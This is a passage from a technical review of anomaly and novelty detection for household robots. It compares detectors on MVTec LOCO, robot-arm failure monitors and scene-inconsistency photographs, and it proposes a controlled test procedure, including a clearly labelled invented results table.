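5. It multiplies the similarity of each pair by exp(−d²), where d is the pair's remaining distance, and averages the results.

Suppose four pairs each have a similarity of 0.9. If all of them line up exactly, the score is 0.90. If one pair remains a distance of 1 apart, its contribution falls from 0.9 to 0.33 and the score falls to 0.76. Moving or turning the whole cup does not change the score, because the transform in step 3 compensates for it.

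A transform this flexible can bring any three points that don't lie on a line exactly onto any other three. If the rim, base and handle had only one point each, a cup with a misplaced handle would therefore usually fit a normal cup perfectly. The method needs several points per part to constrain the transform, so each part must be large enough to cover several patches.

On the generated objects, the full version caught 53.6% of the anomalies at a 5% false positive rate. This is a big improvement over maximum concept matching, but less impressive than the AUROC of 94.2%. It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the composition score, since the fast version caught 42.0% without it. Liu and colleagues measured each score's contribution on an ordinary benchmark with 54 classes, where the anomalies were unfamiliar kinds of image.

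The full method processes about 1.5 images a second on a server with a powerful graphics card, compared with 89 for maximum concept matching and 85 for the fast version. That is too slow for a camera that sends two images a second, but a robot could use it for a single check before pressing a toaster's lever.

Changes of viewpoint also reduce its accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested 104 everyday classes in ordinary ImageNet photographs and in ObjectNet, a collection with cluttered backgrounds and extreme viewpoints. The share of anomalies that went undetected (FPR95) rose from 10.0% to 23.9%. Those anomalies came from other image collections, and a misplaced part might be even harder to detect from an unusual angle.

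### Breakfast boxes and juice bottles

Real photographs of wrong combinations come from MVTec, a machine-vision company, which published the dataset MVTec LOCO in 2022. It contains 3,644 images of five products. A structural anomaly adds something visibly new in one place, such as a scratch, a dent or dirt. A logical anomaly breaks a rule about the product even though each part may look normal. Two of the products resemble things in a kitchen:

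| Product | Rules for a normal one | Structural anomaly | Logical anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast box | Two tangerines and a nectarine on the left, fixed shares of cereal and a banana-and-almond mix on the right | A damaged tangerine | Too many banana chips and almonds |
| Juice bottle | A fruit icon that matches the juice, a second label below it, a fixed fill level | Dirt in the juice | A cherry icon on orange juice |

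The damaged tangerine is a new state, and the cherry icon on orange juice is a new co-occurrence. On other bottles, the icon is slightly out of place, which is a new arrangement. Extra almonds change only the amount. The usual "logical" score averages over all of these, so a detector can score well by measuring amounts and still miss changes in position.

According to *LogicQA* (2025), the dataset has 351 normal training images of the breakfast box and 335 of the juice bottle. The test images include 83 logical anomalies for the box and 142 for the bottle.

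### Patch memories and wrong combinations

PatchCore, a widely used detector, compares each patch with patches from all the normal images, as the patch detector in the driving tests does. In *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) list its AUROC as 87.7% on structural anomalies and 79.7% on logical ones. The score is probably lower on logical anomalies for the same reason as with the stop sign on the billboard, since the cherry icon and the orange juice can each match a different normal bottle.

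An older detector, SPADE, first finds the normal images most similar to the new one and compares patches only with those. If these all show orange-juice bottles, a cherry icon in the new image has no good match. *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists SPADE at 70.9% on logical anomalies and 66.8% on structural ones, whereas PatchCore does better on structural anomalies. SPADE scores lower than PatchCore on both, but limiting the comparison to similar images is easy to try with a newer encoder.

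SINBAD, by contrast, largely discards position. It records how often different visual features occur in an image and compares these frequencies with those of normal images. It still scores 91.2% on logical anomalies, including 97.7% on breakfast boxes and 97.1% on juice bottles. Most of the logical anomalies in these two products must therefore change what is in the picture or how much of it. Moving a fork from the counter into a toaster changes the feature frequencies very little, so a high score on MVTec LOCO doesn't establish that a detector would notice the move.

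*TMUAD* (2025) describes a detector that missed an error in a box meant to hold one pushpin per compartment. The total number of pins was normal, but one compartment held two. The paper attributes the difficulty to the compartments, which detectors generally treat as background. A detector could miss a fork in a toaster for the same reason if it tracked the cutlery but treated the appliances as background.

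Li and colleagues combined five scores without training a network: two based on feature frequencies, two on patch memories and one on counts of named objects. They divided each score by its 99th percentile on normal images, so 1 marks the edge of normal for each. They then added the sixth powers and took the sixth root. If all five scores are 0.8, the total is 1.05. If one rises to 1.5, the total rises to 1.52, while the average rises only from 0.80 to 0.94. Someone building a detector for a kitchen could use the same formula to combine whole-image, patch and object scores.

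The table compares these detectors with two that divide each product into parts. CSAD learns to find the parts without manual labels, while PSAD needs a few images with labelled parts.

| Detector | What it compares | Logical AUROC | Structural AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | Patches from the most similar images | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| PatchCore | Patches from all images | 79.7% | 87.7% |
| SINBAD | Frequencies of features | 91.2% | 85.5% |
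| Li and colleagues | Patches, frequencies and counts | 89.0% | 95.9% |
| CSAD | Segmented parts and patches | 96.7% | 94.0% |
| PSAD | Segmented parts and patches, with some labels | 98.1% | 91.6% |

Detectors based on CLIP do much worse when they have no normal images of the product. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) reports 57.3% on logical anomalies for AnomalyCLIP, which uses no normal images and so has no reference showing that a breakfast box should contain two tangerines. *TMUAD* reports that with four normal images, the CLIP-based detectors WinCLIP+ and PromptAD reach 71.3% and 73.5%, slightly above PatchCore's 68.7%. *TMUAD*'s figures combine logical and structural anomalies, so they don't show whether CLIP handles one kind better than the other.

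### The best recent results

*LogiCo* (Zhang, Xu and Zhou, 2026) has the highest combined score among recent methods, 96.3%. Its detector first assigns every patch to a named part, such as "orange", and replaces the patch's embedding with the average for that part, producing a simplified map of where each part is. During training, the researchers delete, swap, add or shrink parts in this map, and a network learns to produce the patch embeddings of the original normal image. The detector then flags places in a new image where the network's output differs from the real embeddings. Another network checks the map for wrong quantities. Unlike SINBAD, this detector keeps the layout throughout.

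Its lead over earlier methods is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues list 93.2% for SALAD, which also models a map of the parts, but *SALAD* (2025) reports 96.1%. This three-point difference is as large as the lead.

The larger problem for a robot is that all these scores come from images with controlled lighting and camera position. Efe and Temizel left some test images unchanged, darkened others by 20%, 40% or 60%, and shrank the rest by 5%, 10% or 15%. They chose the change at random for each image, and none of the changes affected whether the product was correct:

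| Detector | Logical AUROC, original images | Logical AUROC, mixed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 62.3% |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 65.7% |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 93.2% | 92.5% |

Shrinking an image by 10% is roughly like moving the camera from 1 metre to 1.11 metres away, which a mobile robot could easily do. The researchers filled the empty border by repeating the edge pixels, and a detector may flag that border as unusual, so actually moving the camera back could do less harm. But real dim light also adds noise and uneven shadows, which this test left out.

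A separate threshold for each lighting level and distance would help SALAD more than CSAD. When Efe and Temizel tested each altered condition separately, SALAD averaged 85.6% and CSAD 75.0%. Much of SALAD's loss came from scores that rose for both normal and anomalous images, which a different threshold can correct. CSAD's loss came mostly from getting worse at distinguishing normal images from anomalous ones.

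Efe and Temizel's own classifier learns from edited photographs instead of comparing each image with stored normal ones. For each product, a person describes the rules, a language model proposes 20 ways to break them, and an image editor applies these to normal photographs. People check the edits, and the classifier then learns to distinguish them from the originals. The version in the table was not trained on darkened or shrunken images, yet it lost only 0.7 points. As with a list of alarm phrases, a person or a language model has to think of a fork in a toaster beforehand. The researchers did not separately measure how well the classifier catches violations missing from its list.

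### From fixed layouts to loose objects

The failures in these tests apply to a kitchen more readily than the successes do. A fork in a toaster is still as recognisable as a cup with a misplaced handle. A detector that compares each patch of an image with stored patches can match the fork to an image from one morning and the toaster slot to an image from another, and so miss that the combination is new.

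The successes depend on the products having very few normal layouts. A cup's handle has one proper place, and every normal breakfast box has its fruit on the left. Loose objects can be arranged in many more ways. If ten objects in a kitchen each have five usual places, they can form 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, normal arrangements, and 1,000 images can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A detector that learned those arrangements as strictly as a breakfast box's layout would raise false alarms almost every day, while one that learned to accept forks anywhere would miss a fork in the toaster.

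The juice bottle is a better guide to new co-occurrences. A bottle with the wrong icon for its juice is like drain cleaner next to a salad bowl, because each pairs familiar things that don't belong together. But there are only three kinds of juice, and the training images show each one with its correct icon many times. Thirty household objects make 435 possible pairs, and many harmless pairs will be missing from the nominal training images.

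CoOD's composition score could in principle be extended to a scene. The toaster's patches would determine the transform, and the patches of a moved fork would then not line up. But the score uses the stored picture with the smallest misfit, and it compares positions only in two dimensions. If the nominal set contained one picture of a fork held in front of the toaster, a fork in the slot might fit it almost perfectly.

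*ObjectCore* (2026) describes a detector that needs only a few normal images and is better suited to a kitchen. It represents a picture as a collection of objects and pairs them one to one with the objects in the most similar stored picture, so an extra or missing object should stand out even if the others have moved. Whether it detects the fork in the slot depends on what each object's representation contains. If the representation describes only appearance, the fork in the slot will match the fork on the counter, and the detector will not flag it.

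## Tests with household scenes and robot arms

No study published through 2026 appears to have tested an embedding-based detector by moving a familiar household object or changing its state. The What'sUp photographs would suit such a test, but Kamath and colleagues used them only for captions and embedding arithmetic.

The closest evidence comes from tests with robot arms at tables and with photographs of rooms where something is out of place. Most of the robot studies either added an object or measured whether the robot failed at its task rather than whether the scene was new.

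### Blocks, bowls and an extra object

Besides their driving tests, Elhafsi and colleagues tried their language-model monitor on a simulated robot arm. CLIPort, a learned policy, controlled the arm. A learned policy is a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements, and this one had been trained by imitation on many tabletop tasks. Here it had to put two blocks of one colour into bowls of another colour.

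The researchers added one object to the table. In 250 episodes, it looked nothing like the blocks or bowls, such as a honey dipper. In another 250, it resembled one of them, such as a spatula whose square purple head could be mistaken for a purple block. Many of these objects had already appeared in other CLIPort tasks, so the novelty was mostly in seeing them together with the blocks and bowls. The researchers did not test new arrangements or states of the blocks and bowls themselves.

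The monitor received a list of objects from the simulator, not from a camera, and checked whether any of them could be mistaken for a block or bowl. For comparison, the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Such a network usually rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately, so the rebuilding error served as the anomaly score. The threshold was the 95th percentile of this error on training examples that CLIPort had handled successfully. An autoencoder of this kind compares pixels, so the experiment didn't test a detector that compares embeddings.

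| | Neutral object added | Lookalike object added |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that people flagged | 0% | 100% |
| Episodes that the language model flagged | 16% | 86% |
| Episodes that the autoencoder flagged | 24% | 51% |
| Episodes in which the arm failed | 46% | 54% |

Elhafsi and colleagues describe the autoencoder's 51% as only slightly better than random guessing. That treats random guessing as a coin toss, but a detector that raised random alarms at the intended rate would flag about 5% of episodes. A better comparison is the autoencoder's alarm rate on the same tabletop with no extra object, which the published results table omits. The autoencoder also flagged lookalikes twice as often as neutral objects, which is odd because lookalikes should blend in better. Size may explain this, since several lookalikes were boxes or towels, which probably cover more pixels than a screwdriver.

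Neither detector predicted the arm's failures well. With an extra object on the table, the arm failed in 250 of 500 episodes. The language model flagged 130 of the failures and 125 of the successes, while the autoencoder flagged 103 failures and 84 successes. The language model agreed fairly well with people about which objects looked confusing, but CLIPort often failed for reasons nobody could identify, such as reaching repeatedly for an empty part of the table.

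CLIPort failed in about 30% of episodes without any extra object. Adding a neutral object raised the failure rate to 46%, even though people had flagged none of those scenes. A new combination of objects that looks harmless to a person can therefore still disrupt a robot, which is a reason to want a detector that reacts to it.

### Failure detectors for robot arms

Much of the newer work uses embeddings from the robot's policy. Before choosing a movement, a learned policy turns camera images, and often joint positions, into an internal vector, which a detector can compare with vectors from earlier runs. Because the policy learned its embedding to choose movements, the embedding may preserve a small detail that matters for the task and that CLIP would lose. But it may also drop anything that never affected the movements.

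Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, used the average cosine distance to the nearest 5 or 10 stored policy embeddings. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine scores in the FAIL-Detect system. The detector in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) measures the distance from each camera image to its nearest stored embedding as a robot reaches for a door handle. *RC-NF* (2026) describes a monitor that learns normal behaviour for each task.

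| Study | What changed | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | Coloured lighting, table colour, table height | New look |
| Majumdar and colleagues | A trash can, laptop, candle or nearby person | Mostly new object |
| Xu and colleagues | Camera 10 cm higher, green towel instead of white or gray | New look |
| Xu and colleagues | Crumpled towel plus an unfamiliar spatula | New state and new object together |
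| Xu and colleagues | A person pulls the towel out of place | New arrangement, but similar cases in training |
| *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* | Blocked view, covered door handle, wrong path | New object or new look |
| *RC-NF* | Open gripper, slipping grip, misaligned movement | New arrangement of gripper and object |

Majumdar and colleagues wanted to forecast how often a policy would succeed under new conditions without running the robot, rather than raise alarms during a task. They edited 100 ordinary images to show each condition, such as blue lighting, and counted how many the detector flagged. If it flagged 90 of them, they predicted a success rate of 10%. To make this work, they set the threshold so that the detector flagged about 35% of ordinary images, matching the policy's usual failure rate. A household robot couldn't use that threshold for alarms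 because too many of them would be false.

The forecasts were good, with predicted and real success rates differing by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other across twelve conditions. For example, the detector correctly predicted that raising or lowering the table would hurt one policy far more than a person standing nearby. That policy's real success rate fell from about 65% to 10% when the table height changed, but hardly moved when a person stood close.

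The same result is a reason for caution about novelty detection, because the detector correctly predicted the robot's success while largely failing to flag new things in view. The policy performed well with unfamiliar objects and with the person present, as the detector predicted, so adding them can't have pushed many images over the threshold. Similarly, a fork in a toaster's slot might make little difference to a policy that has learned to press the lever, because the contents of the slot never affected how it should move its arm.

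### When failure and novelty come apart

FAIL-Detect also shows the difference between failure and novelty. Its best-performing score, logpZO, uses a network trained on successful runs to turn familiar observations into Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of the network's output vector, which should be larger for an unfamiliar observation. The threshold also comes from successful runs and changes during the task, so a half-folded towel can be normal in the middle of a run but abnormal at the start. Under the method's statistical assumptions, at most a chosen share of new successful runs will ever cross the threshold.

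Xu and colleagues compared logpZO with PCA-kmeans, which of their scores is the most like an ordinary memory-based detector. PCA-kmeans reduces the stored policy embeddings to fewer dimensions, groups them into 64 clusters and measures how far a new embedding is from the nearest cluster centre. In simulation, logpZO was among the three most accurate scores in 11 of 16 comparisons, and PCA-kmeans was in 3. On the real robot, logpZO was in the top three in 9 of 12 comparisons and PCA-kmeans in 7, but these results are based on only about 50 runs per task.

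The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes accepted, so guessing gives 50%. A builder should expect somewhat lower accuracy, because the best score for each setting was chosen after the results were known.

When the robot started with the crumpled towel and the spatula, or with the green towel, thresholds set from ordinary runs often led to alarms on nearly every run, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues count those alarms as errors, though they would be correct for a novelty detector. The spatula was there whenever the towel started out crumpled, so it's unclear which of them raised the score. It's also unclear how new the crumpling was, since it appeared in up to about 15% of the training data according to the main text, but a caption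 describes it as absent.

The pulled towel is a clearer example of rearrangement because no new object stays on the table. But the training data sometimes showed the robot recovering from a similar position, so the researchers treated the scene as familiar. They counted an alarm as a mistake if the robot finished folding the towel.

Some ordinary failures in the simulated tasks are closer to the toaster problem. When the arm had to put a square part on a peg, the part sometimes slipped out of the gripper or landed at an angle. Every object was familiar and only the arrangement was wrong. In one such run, logpZO rose sharply as the gripper lost its hold. But the score also used readings from the robot's joints, so it may have risen because the empty gripper closed further than usual. Xu and colleagues found that the learned scores sometimes relied on simple information, such as whether the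 gripper was open, instead of the images. Joint readings would not help detect a fork that someone else had left in a toaster.

Two other methods differ in what they learn from. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses only successful runs. One network with fixed random weights turns each policy embedding into an arbitrary output, and a second network learns to copy that output for familiar observations. The second network copies less accurately for unfamiliar observations, and the size of its error is the score. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the internal features of a vision-language-action model, a large policy that follows written instructions, to predict whether the task is failing. SAFE is therefore closer to a probe than to a distance measure. It can use a faint signal in the embedding only if its training has linked that signal to failure.

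Researchers have reason to concentrate on failure because, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out, an observation can differ from the training data without causing the policy to fail. A robot that stopped for every new tablecloth would be impractical. In the toaster case, though, a dangerous run can count as a success. If the task is to press the lever, the robot succeeds when the lever goes down, even if there is a fork in the slot. A perfect failure detector would not raise an alarm unless its designers had included the fork in their definition of failure.

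### Normal for one task, abnormal for another

*RC-NF* tested anomalies involving a robot and familiar objects, and its results show a problem for any detector with a single nominal set. In the misalignment cases, the arm made movements that belonged to other tasks. These movements were easier to detect when the training data left out those tasks, because they were then unfamiliar. When the training data included those tasks, the monitor had to know which task the robot was doing. *RC-NF* reports that without this information, performance dropped to around 0.6, where 1 is perfect.

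Whether an arrangement of household objects is normal can depend on the task. A knife halfway through a loaf is normal while someone slices bread but abnormal when the robot is about to put the loaf in a cupboard. A detector that keeps every recorded image in one store would accept the knife in both cases, however well its embeddings captured the arrangement. The builder could keep a separate store for each task, but each store would then hold fewer images and the false alarm rate would be harder to control.

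### Unfamiliar objects on a known table

AnomNOVIC, a system for finding unfamiliar objects, does much better because its task is easier. Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter (*Identifying the Unknown*, 2026) built it for a humanoid robot that sits at a table. They took 7,500 pictures of the table with nothing new on it, varying the lighting and the positions of the robot's head and arms. A masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden squares of an image, then learned from these pictures what the clear table looks like.

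During training, the researchers pasted between 2 and 25 pictures of objects onto each image and taught the network both to rebuild the table without them and to mark where they were. When a real object appears, the network leaves it out of the rebuilt image, and the system draws a box around the area that differs. NOVIC, a classifier based on CLIP, names the object only after this step, so CLIP plays no part in deciding whether something is anomalous.

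The main test used 585 images with various combinations of 28 objects. AnomNOVIC found objects of any kind with an average precision of 88.2%, or 91.2% when a second model refined the boxes. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area they covered together. Identifying an unfamiliar object on a known table was much harder than finding it. When the system also had to name each object without a list of candidates, its best figure on the same images was 49.8%.

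These results concern only new objects. A cup and a plate on the table are both anomalies, whether the cup is on the plate or beside it, because neither appears in the reference. In a second version of the test, some objects were already in the training images and counted as normal. The average precision for finding the others was 84.4%, or 87.0% with refined boxes. Allgeuer and colleagues don't report what happens when one of the familiar objects moves. That case matters in a kitchen, where the fork and the toaster would both count as normal.

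A builder could still use the method by limiting the workspace to a small area, such as the slot of a toaster, which is usually empty or holds bread. If the reference images were all close-ups of the slot in those two states, a fork there would be a new object, and the network wouldn't have to represent any relation between objects. The close-up matters because AnomNOVIC reduces its images to 224 pixels across. A typical test object shrank from 99 pixels wide to about 14, so without a close-up, part of a fork could disappear. As in the drone test, the builder would also have to list the dangerous places in advance.

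### Photographs of rooms with something out of place

Psychologists have better pictures for testing arrangement than roboticists do. SCEGRAM is a collection of photographs of 62 indoor scenes, taken in real homes with the camera on a tripod. One bathroom appears with toilet paper on its holder, on the toilet seat and in midair above the toilet. Three more photographs show a cup in the same places. Most tests mix new arrangements, such as toilet paper on the seat, with new co-occurrences, such as a cup on the paper holder, but this set separates them.

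In *Scene Grammar in Human and Machine Recognition of Objects and Scenes*, Bayat, Koh and colleagues (2018) showed 20 people the ordinary photographs and the most extreme ones, such as a kitchen sponge floating in a bedroom. They had five seconds to look for an object that didn't belong. On average, 31.5% of their fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one point) landed on the odd object, compared with 11.3% on the matching object in an ordinary scene. A simple classifier given only this percentage told odd scenes from ordinary ones 86% of the time.

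Some of that effect came from size, because the odd objects took up 4% of the image on average and the ordinary ones 2.7%. After the researchers removed pictures with large or central objects, the classifier was still right 81% of the time. But a floating sponge in a bedroom is odd both because it floats and because it is in a bedroom, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

Another study, *Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements*, changed only which object was present in 36 SCEGRAM scenes. For example, a flip-flop replaced a hairbrush on a bathroom sink. People again looked more at the object that didn't belong. But when other people rated how meaningful each part of the image was, they didn't rate the odd objects higher. Anyone collecting human judgements to test a detector should therefore ask whether an object belongs where it is, rather than how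 meaningful it is.

Researchers have mostly used these pictures to test whether image models recognize what they show, rather than to test novelty detection. Bayat and colleagues used two versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The version trained on objects was wrong for 34 of the 62 ordinary scenes and 42 of the odd ones. The version trained to name places had error rates of 33% on ordinary scenes and 42% on odd ones. In one case, an odd object made it mistake a kitchen for a shower.

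The AlexNet results suggest that a drop in recognition would be an unreliable alarm for a label-based detector. When the odd object appeared, the place classifier's confidence in its top answer fell in 36 of the 62 scenes but rose in the other 26. A detector based on confidence would have ranked those 26 odd scenes as more normal than their ordinary versions.

*Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* reports a larger effect with VGG-16, another older classifier. VGG-16's accuracy at naming objects fell by 27 percentage points when they appeared in an unsuitable setting, such as a hatchet in a supermarket instead of a forest. In two earlier studies, people's accuracy fell by 13 or 14 points. The network's response to an object depends on its surroundings, so a new combination of objects can change that response. However, these experiments put objects in entirely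 the wrong kind of place, and neither classifier is closely related to CLIP or DINOv2.

Newer collections offer more pictures but fewer arrangements. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) uses an image generator to replace an object with alternatives that suit the scene to different degrees. It picks the alternatives by comparing embeddings of the scene's name and the object's name, which could favor a detector that uses similar embeddings. Flaws in the pictures could also trigger an alarm, as with the generated cups. The same paper describes VISIONS, a set of 1,136 indoor images that avoids the first problem by including people's ratings of how well each object fits.

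*ObScene database* provides similar ratings for 898 pairs of objects and scenes. It also describes ObjAct, a set of 120 scenes in which a person does something with a suitable or unsuitable object. These collections mainly vary which object is present, so they are useful for testing new co-occurrences but not new arrangements.

All of these pictures also rely on what people in general find odd, while a memory-based detector relies on what one household has done before. If a family always leaves its spare toilet paper on the toilet seat, SCEGRAM's odd bathroom matches their robot's memory, and paper on the holder is the new arrangement.

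## How to test a detector on a household's own objects

What counts as normal depends on the household, so published scores can't show whether a detector will notice a fork in a particular household's toaster. To find out, someone has to rearrange that household's own objects and count how often the detector raises an alarm.

Factory inspection offers a good model for such a test. In *VID-AD*, Nakata, Zou and colleagues (2026) photographed ten small scenes, each with two rules, and kept the rules fixed while changing only the background, light or focus. In one scene, a fork, a plate and a spoon must lie in that order from left to right. The anomalies include the wrong order, so the dataset partly addresses the lack of tests that rearrange household objects.

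In *EviRef*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran several detectors on these pictures. One that compared whole-image CLIP embeddings with their five nearest neighbours had an average AUROC of 71.5%. PatchCore, which compares image patches, had 50.3%, about the same as guessing. But these averages also cover wrong numbers, lengths and types of object, and the paper gives no separate CLIP result for the tableware, so we don't know whether CLIP detected a misplaced fork.

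### The procedure

1. Record at least twelve sessions on different days, including unusual but harmless ones such as baking. A session is one continuous stretch of recording, such as a breakfast.
2. Assign whole sessions at random, for example eight to the stored nominal set and four to setting the threshold.
3. Choose the encoder, the image crop and the scoring method using practice scenes with objects that will not appear in the test.
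4. Set the threshold from the four held-out sessions. Then freeze it, along with every other setting.
5. List the test scenes and ask another member of the household to mark each one as ordinary or odd before anyone sees a score.
6. On new days, stage the matched scenes one after another in random order and photograph them from the same position. Unplug the toaster first, and use empty bottles in place of dangerous liquids.
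7. Run the frozen detector once and report the alarms for each kind of scene separately.

The session numbers are a starting point, not an established minimum. The flag rate also needs to be checked separately for each of the four threshold sessions. If the detector flags 1% of images in three sessions of equal length and 17% in the fourth, the average is 5%, but the rate on a new day could be very different.

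In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) separate their data in a similar way for a failure detector in simulated kitchens. They assign each combination of task, scene and starting position to one group before recording anything, so near-identical runs cannot end up in different groups. They also set the threshold on one set of successful runs and measure false alarms on another.

A threshold that flags 5% of images can interrupt far more than 5% of a robot's visits to the kitchen. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a detector that sets its threshold using the highest smoothed score from each normal run, so the chosen false alarm rate applies to whole runs. A builder can do the same with visits, but needs at least 19 of them for a 5% rate. The threshold is usually the k-th lowest of the n maxima, where k is 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded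 up. With 18 visits, k is 19, but there are only 18 maxima.

### Seven matched sets

| Set | Example | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scene | Fork beside the toaster | The threshold sessions | Whether the false alarm rate holds on a new day |
| Ordinary rearrangement | Fork on the toaster's other side | Ordinary scene | Response to any movement |
| Odd rearrangement | Fork in the toaster's slot | Ordinary rearrangement | Response to the new relation |
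| Changed state | Broken plate | Intact plate of the same design in the same place | Response to the object's condition |
| Familiar objects never seen together | Toothbrush on the breadboard | Wooden spoon on the breadboard | Response to the new pairing |
| Unseen object | Waffle iron on the counter | Familiar pot of similar size in the same place | Response to a new kind of object |
| Changed light or room | Yellow lamp, nothing moved | Ordinary scene | Response to appearance alone |

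The decisive test compares odd rearrangements with ordinary ones. For example, a fork usually found beside the toaster can be put inside it or moved to a new spot beside it. Both changes move the fork about the same distance, and neither puts it exactly where a stored image shows it. If the detector flags both equally often, it is responding to movement, and its alarms are no evidence that it notices the fork is inside the toaster.

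Including harmless movements in the ordinary version shows whether a detector mistakes them for anomalies. Huang and colleagues' full method, which adds two scores based on a map of the scene's parts to the CLIP score, made this mistake. When a tray of correctly arranged cookies was turned by about 45 degrees, all three scores rose, and the picture ranked as more anomalous than 86% of the real anomalies in its group.

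The two versions should also hide the same amount of the fork. The toaster's slot covers part of it, so a good partner picture shows the fork lying partly behind the toaster. Otherwise, the detector may be responding only to the fork being partly hidden.

In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) recommend the same approach for testing robots' skills. They change one thing at a time, treating lighting, viewpoint, object position and new objects as separate factors. They also warn that recreating a scene from someone else's data can introduce unintended changes.

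This problem can arise even in a team's own laboratory. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding robot that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, then failed all eight runs from the same starting positions after the lab was reorganised. The team recommends overlaying an earlier photograph on the live camera view to put objects back in place, and making all comparisons within one session. Someone testing a detector in a kitchen can do both with a phone and a tripod.

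The threshold must stay the same when the light or room changes. Liu, Sun and colleagues kept theirs fixed and reported the results for each harmless change separately. Their system intervened unnecessarily in 4.8% of normal runs. This rose to 5.6% after a background change, 6.1% with slight camera shake, 6.7% after small displacements that corrected themselves, and 7.4% when something briefly blocked the view.

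AUROC can hide this kind of false alarm. When Huang and colleagues stored only pictures with a white background, the CLIP detector's average AUROC on the other four conditions was 60.6%. They compared normal and anomalous pictures within each condition, so if a cable background raised every picture's score equally, the AUROC would not change. In a kitchen, the same rise could make a detector with a fixed threshold set off an alarm on every image.

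### Errors that make a detector look good

Shuffling all the frames before dividing them into groups is an easy mistake. It leaves near-copies of the held-out frames in the store, which makes the threshold so low that almost any picture from a new day exceeds it. If the odd scenes come from a new day and the normal test images do not, the detector will look almost perfect even if it doesn't respond to the fork at all.

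*Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) suggests how much a random split can inflate validation scores. On photographs of wheat, an object detector scored 80.0 on randomly chosen validation images but only 61.5 on separate test images. When the researchers kept related pictures on the same side of the split, the scores were 70.0 and 62.5, which reduced the gap from 18.5 points to 7.5. They counted a validation image as a near-duplicate if its DINOv2 embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to that of any training image.

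Someone testing a detector in a kitchen can calculate the same similarity to find test images that nearly duplicate stored ones, but should not delete every image above 0.95. A photo of a fork in the toaster may be that similar to a stored image, and it is one of the hardest cases in the test.

How strict the split should be depends on where the robot will work. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compared three ways of dividing video frames for a different image task. Accuracy was 17.65 decibels with a random split, 17.28 when the test frames came later in the same scenes and 16.16 when they came from unseen scenes. Splitting by time removed only a quarter of the random split's advantage over unseen scenes. For a robot that stays in one kitchen, most of that advantage is legitimate, because the robot will have seen the same counter before. A robot that will move to other homes should be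 tested in rooms missing from the nominal set, since CLIP raised far more false alarms on unknown roads in the driving tests.

A new texture can also trigger an alarm that seems to be a response to a new arrangement. A tester who buys a cheap fork to spare the good cutlery introduces an unfamiliar handle, much as the Cybertruck introduced an unfamiliar appearance in the driving scenes. *ImageNet-OOD* describes the same problem in standard benchmarks, where detectors can exploit hidden differences in appearance. Every object used in the rearrangement sets should therefore appear in the nominal set. Changes of state are harder to test without introducing new textures, because breaking a plate exposes a rough edge. An alarm triggered by that edge is useful, but it doesn't mean that the detector will detect a burner left on.

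A test that inserts an out-of-place object also needs a harmless one for comparison. For *UMAD* (2024), a robot drove a route and repeated it after people had placed objects along the way, which produced closely aligned pairs of pictures. Such pairs suit a household test well, but if they differ only in an added object, a detector can score well by flagging any addition. The toothbrush on the breadboard therefore has the wooden spoon as its harmless counterpart.

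### Edited pictures

Editing photographs saves work and avoids dangerous scenes, but the editor may leave traces that a detector can pick up. One remedy is to edit the harmless pictures too, so that both groups carry these traces. Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, replaced one object in each of 97,722 photographs and labelled some replacements as suitable for the scene and others as unsuitable.

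The team also tested its trained models on 2,000 unedited photographs in which every object counted as suitable, and took the high accuracy as evidence that the models had not learned to spot editing traces. This check is weak because a model that associated editing traces with unsuitable objects would find none in these photographs and would correctly call the objects suitable. A better check would include unedited photographs of objects in unsuitable places.

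Another control is to ask the editor to change nothing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes this test on 500 pictures. Removing an object shifted a model's answers by an average of 0.096, measured as a difference in probability. That was 0.061 more than the shift from an edit meant to preserve the picture, so the editor alone caused a shift of about 0.035, more than a third of the total. When the model reasoned step by step, the editor's share was more than half.

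A household tester who uses edited pictures should make three versions with the same editor: one with the fork in the toaster slot, one with the fork in an ordinary new place, and one with nothing changed. Taking real photographs is easier for a fork and an unplugged toaster.

### An invented result

Suppose a tester stages 100 separate scenes for each set and takes one picture of each. The following results are invented:

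| Set | Images flagged | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rearrangements | 5 of 100 | 5% | 2% to 11% |
| Odd rearrangements | 12 of 100 | 12% | 7% to 20% |
| Unseen objects | 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| Odd rearrangements and unseen objects pooled | 92 of 200 | 46% | 39% to 53% |

A Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. Its formula is:

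[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

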